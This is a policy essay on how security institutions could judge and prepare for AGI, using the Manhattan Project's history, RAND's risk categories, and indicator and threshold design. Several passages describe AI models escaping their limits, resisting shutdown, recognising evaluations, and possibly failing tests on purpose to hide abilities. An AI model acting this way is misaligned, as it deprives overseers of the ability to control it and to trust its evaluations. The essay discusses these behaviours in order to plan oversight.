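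Agreements with rivals also take years. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in 1987. Generous and colleagues suggest rules on whether countries may attack each other's AI data centers, and measures to reduce misunderstandings about military AI. Negotiators who start early can't write precise limits on a technology that nobody has seen, and a country could sign and cheat. But once one side believes it is about to win, it has much less reason to accept any limit. Governments can begin without agreeing about AGI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without either having to say when AGI would arrive.

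## What evidence should move a security institution

If some preparations for AGI cannot wait for proof, officials have to decide what weaker evidence should make them start. The American government faced the same problem with the atomic bomb. In 1939 a letter signed by Albert Einstein led it to set up a small committee, which moved slowly. The enormous program that followed came about partly because of a 1941 British report that explained how a bomb would work, how much uranium it would need and what it would cost.

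### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

Einstein's letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard helped write, reached President Franklin Roosevelt in October 1939. It warned that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might soon release vast amounts of energy. It said it was "much less certain" that this could lead to powerful bombs, and that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft to carry. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards bureau, and the committee began by providing $6,000 for experiments.

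That response was defensible given the letter's contents, because physicists had good reasons to doubt that a bomb was feasible. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. But more than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to continue. Mixing in water to slow the neutrons might have helped, but the reaction would then have grown so slowly that the uranium would have blown itself apart with little more force than ordinary explosives.

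Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, found a way around both difficulties. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940) describes a bomb made only of uranium-235, the light form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Peierls had published a theory of critical mass a few months earlier but had not put any numbers into it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Frisch then asked him what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235.

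Frisch and Peierls estimated that a fast neutron would travel 2.6 centimeters through uranium-235 before it split a nucleus. A sphere could sustain a chain reaction if its radius was at least 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters. At 15 grams per cubic centimeter, a sphere that size would weigh about 600 grams. The reaction would grow roughly 25,000 times as fast as one with slowed neutrons, fast enough for a huge explosion before the metal flew apart. They thought that about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day.

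They also told officials that the main uncertainty was the critical size, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it. They listed signs that Germany might be working on a bomb, such as purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of a Munich professor who had invented the best separation method. They warned that production would take at least months, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have the weapon.

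Britain set up a group of scientists, codenamed the MAUD Committee, to examine whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Their report covered the physics, the bomb's size and likely damage, the separation plant and the costs (MAUD Committee, 1941). The members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief", which made their conclusion that a bomb would work more credible. They estimated that it would need about 12 kilograms of active material (Wikipedia, *MAUD Committee*). *Tube Alloys*, an encyclopedia article on the British project, puts the cost of a plant making a kilogram a day at about £5 million.

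According to *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush, the wartime research chief, had just received a disappointing report on uranium from the National Academy of Sciences when a draft of the British report arrived in July 1941. He took the British findings to Roosevelt in October and won approval for a much larger effort. In November, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) examined the uranium-235 bomb directly and said that such weapons might dominate warfare within a few years.

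The British numbers were badly wrong. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times the 1940 estimate of 600 grams, and the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges the analysis fundamentally sound. The low estimate may have helped by making a bomb seem more practical. A plant producing 100 grams a day would need six days to make 600 grams but 500 days to make 50 kilograms.

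The numbers in the Frisch-Peierls memorandum were useful mainly because other people could check them. Einstein's letter relied on officials' trust in a famous scientist, whereas the memorandum answered the standard objection and divided the claim into parts that chemists, physicists and engineers could examine separately. A mechanism and a price are not enough by themselves. High Frontier offered both for its missile shield, but its plan failed DARPA's review. The MAUD Committee's investigation, by contrast, made skeptics more confident that a bomb was possible.

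Good evidence also had to reach someone who would act on it. Briggs had received the British reports too, but when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited him in August 1941, he found that Briggs had locked them in a safe without showing them to his committee. Wartime also mattered, because Britain was fighting for survival and the United States was close to joining the war. In peacetime, officials might have asked for more proof.

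### Has AGI had such a moment?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how AI policy researchers often treat the years from 1938 to 1945 as a guide to the present. Jim Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd instead drew a contrast in a February 2025 paper, on which Mitre based his Senate testimony. They argued that physicists could see a technical path to a weapon after the discovery of fission, but that AGI has had no such moment.

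RAND wants the government to plan for AGI anyway. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call AI that replaces or outperforms people a "technically credible possibility". They argue that assuming otherwise could leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt" when AGI arrived.

The contrast is still mostly right in December 2026. AI companies have part of a mechanism, because their models improve fairly predictably with more computing power and data. But nobody knows how much more it would take to produce a model that learns a job as people do, or what that would cost. AI research may have the closest equivalent to a critical mass. If doubling the total research effort would more than double the efficiency of AI software, progress could feed on itself, much as a chain reaction grows when each split nucleus splits more than one other. Estimates of how much efficiency would rise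 are too rough to show whether this would happen.

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how outsiders could tell when a crash program could reach AGI within a few years. They suggested watching for a list of solvable subproblems, a known relation between spending and results, a greater need for equipment than for genius, several approaches that teams could try at once, quick feedback from experiments, and unusual behavior by companies and governments.

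In 2020 no AI laboratory had attracted even several billion dollars a year, and "Roadmap to a Roadmap" took this as a sign that the path to AGI was not yet clear. The paper estimated that a Manhattan-scale effort would cost about $80 billion a year and considered that beyond the means of private companies. By 2025 four American technology companies were together investing more than $300 billion a year, much of it in AI data centers. This spending is good evidence that the companies know how to turn money into better AI, but weaker evidence that the result will be AGI, since a data center can also pay for itself by serving today's products.

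AGI may never have a moment like the MAUD report. Lawfare argues that it will be a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon" that wins by existing. A model that falls short of AGI can still find flaws in software, whereas less than a critical mass of uranium is useless as a bomb. Officials can therefore test weaker versions of the technology, which nobody could do with a bomb in 1941. Levin and Maas also allow that one last discovery could produce AGI suddenly, before anyone could see the path to it.

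### RAND's five problems

Mitre's testimony divides the danger into five problems. Separating them makes evidence easier to find, because each could arise at a different time. The last column of the table gives examples of evidence that would suggest a problem was close.

| Problem | What could happen | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One cyberattack leaves an enemy unable to retaliate in kind | AI repeatedly defeats well-defended copies of military networks |
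| Systemic shifts | Countries that adopt AI widely gain power over those that don't | Units with AI beat similar units without it in realistic exercises |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI guides amateurs through making a dangerous weapon | In safe trials, novices with AI complete steps that other novices cannot |
| Artificial entities | AI acts beyond human control and may resist being turned off | Agents escape their limits in tests or ordinary use |
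| Instability | Fear of a rival's lead causes an arms race or an attack | Secret crash programs or threats against data centers |

In a June 2025 talk, Mitre said that no wonder weapon yet existed and that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that keeps its best model secret to stop amateurs from misusing it may also keep it from most of its own forces. Since then, the Hugging Face break-in has made the evidence about agents escaping control stronger than the evidence of a decisive weapon. An official who asks only whether AGI is near would miss this difference.

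Mitre asked the senators about a company that announces a model equal to a million programmers in the top 1%. The question is useful because it describes something a model can do without using the word AGI. But the announcement would be a poor warning sign because the company would choose when to make it.

Officials can break the question into parts they can measure earlier. They can test how many of top programmers' tasks a model completes, how much supervision it needs, and how many copies the available chips could run. A model might match excellent programmers while a million copies would still cost too much to run, which would give the government some warning.

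### What each indicator is worth

A good indicator is much more likely to appear if AGI is near than if it is far off, and it appears early enough for officials to respond.

| Indicator | How well it separates near from far | When it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent capability tests | Well, if the tasks are realistic | Early | Models may recognize tests |
| AI's share of AI research | Very well, if measured honestly | Fairly early | Companies do most of the measuring |
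| Real-world incidents | Well for loss of control, less well for AGI | Late and irregularly | Rare and often disputed |
| Rivals' spending | Weakly | Early | Rivals copy each other's fears |
| Expert surveys | Weakly | Early | Answers depend on wording and on who replies |
| Market prices | Weakly | Continuously | Profits and interest rates move them too |

Independent tests deserve the most money, but officials need to choose the tasks carefully. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research. Participants thought academic benchmarks, such as law school entrance exam scores, were a poor guide to strategic danger. They preferred to ask whether AI could automate research, work alone for long periods or contribute to military decisions. The Future of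 Life Institute funded both the meeting and the IST survey, so they are not fully independent signs of official concern.

The Pentagon's usual measure of technical maturity is also a poor fit for AI. Its scale of "technology readiness levels" runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in the field. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI system can reach level 7 by working in one realistic demonstration and then fail on unfamiliar data. It proposes also assessing the system's alignment, its training data and how well its users understand it. This framework deliberately leaves out AGI, so the Pentagon could not use even this improved scale to judge whether AGI was close.

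Models may also detect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well in such a test might behave differently elsewhere, so its good behavior is only weak reassurance, though bad behavior is still a serious warning.

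In tests of what an AI model can do, officials should give a surprising success more weight than a surprising failure, provided the testers kept the problem secret. A model could fail on purpose to hide an ability, but it cannot solve a hard new problem without the ability to do so.

The share of AI research done by AI bears most directly on whether AI progress will speed up. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, which is an obvious weakness.

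Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't imply that research is going much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go 2 times as fast, and at 90% it would go 10 times as fast, so automating the last few tasks can speed up research more than automating the first half. This calculation ignores the help AI gives with work that people lead, which may be why METR measured faster progress at Anthropic than the 26% would imply.

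*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus drew the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because the study measures results, it is stronger evidence than a company's rating of its own staff, but it covers only eight tasks and does not show that AI can choose which problems a laboratory should work on.

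Incidents show what happens outside a test, but they can't be produced on demand, and a government that relies on them will be caught by surprise at least once. They can also mislead, because an agent that escapes its limits shows that its controls failed but might still be much less capable than AGI.

Rivals' spending can reveal what they believe. Levin and Maas suggest that when a well-informed company or government behaves unusually, outsiders should ask what it knows. But such behavior can reveal interest in a technology without showing how close a rival is to building it. Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb correctly noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany was interested in uranium, but it never came close to building a bomb.

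Surveys are cheap and give early warning of changes in opinion, but respondents' views are rarely independent of one another. Repeating a survey with the same wording and respondents would help, because a change in their answers would be more informative than the average date they predict for AGI.

One argument for using market prices as evidence is that investors lose money when they are wrong. But shares in an AI company can rise because its chatbot sells well, and Nvidia's share price fell after DeepSeek's release partly because investors misread a cost figure. Some economists think long-term interest rates are a better guide. People who expected AGI to make them far richer, or to kill them, would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. However, government deficits also raise interest rates, and prices contain little information about secret projects.

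Officials should check whether indicators are independent before combining them. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that AGI is near and see a test result that is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to 43%. A second, independent sign that is twice as likely if AGI is near would raise it to 60%. But if the second sign is a survey of experts who were reacting to the same test, the estimate should barely move from 43%.

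### Deciding in advance

An official who decides what a result means only after seeing it can always find a reason to keep the existing plan. Writing down beforehand what would change the plan makes this harder. Nitze did this for missile defense, and Frisch and Peierls named the measurement that could have proved them wrong.

A usable threshold specifies who will measure what, and what action will follow. The Pentagon might decide, for instance, that if government testers see a model complete half of a secret set of week-long software projects without help, it will release $300 million within 30 days to repair its networks. Congress would have to approve the money beforehand, because if crossing the threshold only started a new budget request, the money would arrive two years too late.

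Officials should tie each capability threshold to a hedge. Following the decision threshold already described, they can start a cheap hedge on a weak sign but should wait for several strong signs before starting an expensive one. Because hedges take time to prepare, officials also have to set each capability threshold well below the ability they fear.

Some thresholds should trigger spending cuts. For example, if no model passed the test by the end of 2028, the $300 million could go to something else. A plan that can only expand gives skeptics no reason to accept it, and it would repeat the mistake of an institution that does not change its beliefs in response to evidence.

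The same officials should make forecasts that can be scored within months, such as whether any model will pass a particular test by June. A forecast of a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 could take until 2035 to score. After 20 or 30 short-term forecasts, the officials' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, would give their superiors a better idea of whom to trust.

Security institutions can't rely on this evidence if the companies supply all the measurements. Government testers need access to models before release, enough computing power to run them properly and problems that developers have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists lists independent evaluation among its policy options. Mitre wants military users to experiment with AI themselves, partly to find possible routes to a wonder weapon.

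The institution should give one committed skeptic and one committed advocate the same models, classified information and time with senior leaders. Before each test, both should have to say what result they expect and what would change their minds. The 1976 Team B exercise shows why both are needed, because the CIA gave access to a panel of outsiders who already thought its estimates of the Soviet threat were too mild. The steering committee that Congress ordered could run this process until the committee's authority expires.

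Officials also need practice acting on a threshold. RAND has run "Day After AGI" exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each scenario is also a signpost on a path to an AI-transformed future. A team that has argued about a scenario in an exercise should recognize it sooner if it happens, although exercises can also teach people to expect the wrong crisis.

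### Preparing without settling the forecast

A security institution could also spend less effort predicting AGI and more preparing to respond to it. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that leaders should be ready to adapt whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) prioritizes avoiding disaster over winning a race, whatever course AGI takes.

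Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) turn this into a method in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They criticize governments for ranking risks by likelihood and then preparing for those at the top of the list. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not plan for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which would exclude AGI on most forecasts.

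Their alternative starts with crises in four groups: AI that escapes control, AI that helps someone seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They vary features such as whether anyone intended the harm, so that the set doesn't reflect only one kind of fear. They then list actions a government might need to take, such as shutting down a model or cutting off its computing power. For each crisis, raters judge whether an action would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.

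The full exercise would cover 1,820 combinations of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. In this small pilot, all but one needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with half of them might be little better off than one with none.

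Coordination within government and with other countries came near the top in almost every ranking of the results. But in the ranking limited to actions that could stop a crisis outright, the ability to contain a deployed model came first, and coordination within government fell almost to the bottom.

There are too few ratings to base a budget on, but they support cheap steps such as deciding in advance which agency would lead in each kind of crisis. A skeptic could accept this without changing their estimate for AGI, because an agency would also have to take charge if today's AI agents broke into a hospital network.

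However, the method still relies partly on prediction. It gives every scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios is itself a kind of forecast. Where several scenarios fitted, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe, which could exaggerate the need for drastic powers. They mention an American precedent in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards terrorism too. They also acknowledge that their method identifies what a government should be able to do but not when to invest in it. Governments therefore still need thresholds and an estimate of how likely the danger is to decide when to invest in expensive capabilities.

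### When people ignore or game a threshold

Institutions often ignore their own rules, and find it easiest to do so when following them would be expensive. The Army ignored its rules when it began full development of Future Combat Systems with immature technologies. AI companies have made "if-then" commitments to add protections when a model develops a dangerous ability, but Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals do.

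Small automatic consequences are harder to avoid. If crossing a threshold releases money that Congress has already approved, officials have to act to stop the response rather than to start it. For larger decisions, the law could let the secretary of defense decline to respond but require a written explanation to Congress within 30 days. The secretary could still make a bad decision, but couldn't simply ignore a report.

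People will probably game the tests too, because money will depend on the results. A contractor could train a model on problems like those in the test, and an office that wanted a larger budget could choose a low threshold. A skeptical service could choose one so high that nothing short of AGI would meet it. It would help to keep the problems secret, use several unrelated measures, and separate the testers from the office that receives the money. Small hedges also give people less to gain by cheating.

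Outsiders cannot check a secret threshold, but a rival might learn from a published one exactly when the United States believed AGI was within reach. Mitre warns that beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology, and Levin and Maas fear that a country which thinks it can sprint to AGI will assume that others can too. The government could publish the thresholds that trigger defensive repairs and show Congress the rest in private.

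The hardest danger to plan for is a result that nobody listed. In early 1939, an official watching for heavier bombers and better explosives would have had no threshold that a paper on splitting uranium could meet. To catch such results, the skeptic and the advocate could each have the right to demand one immediate review a year, on any evidence they chose. They would waste some of those reviews, but hearing about the next Frisch–Peierls memorandum before someone files it away is worth a few days of senior officials' time.
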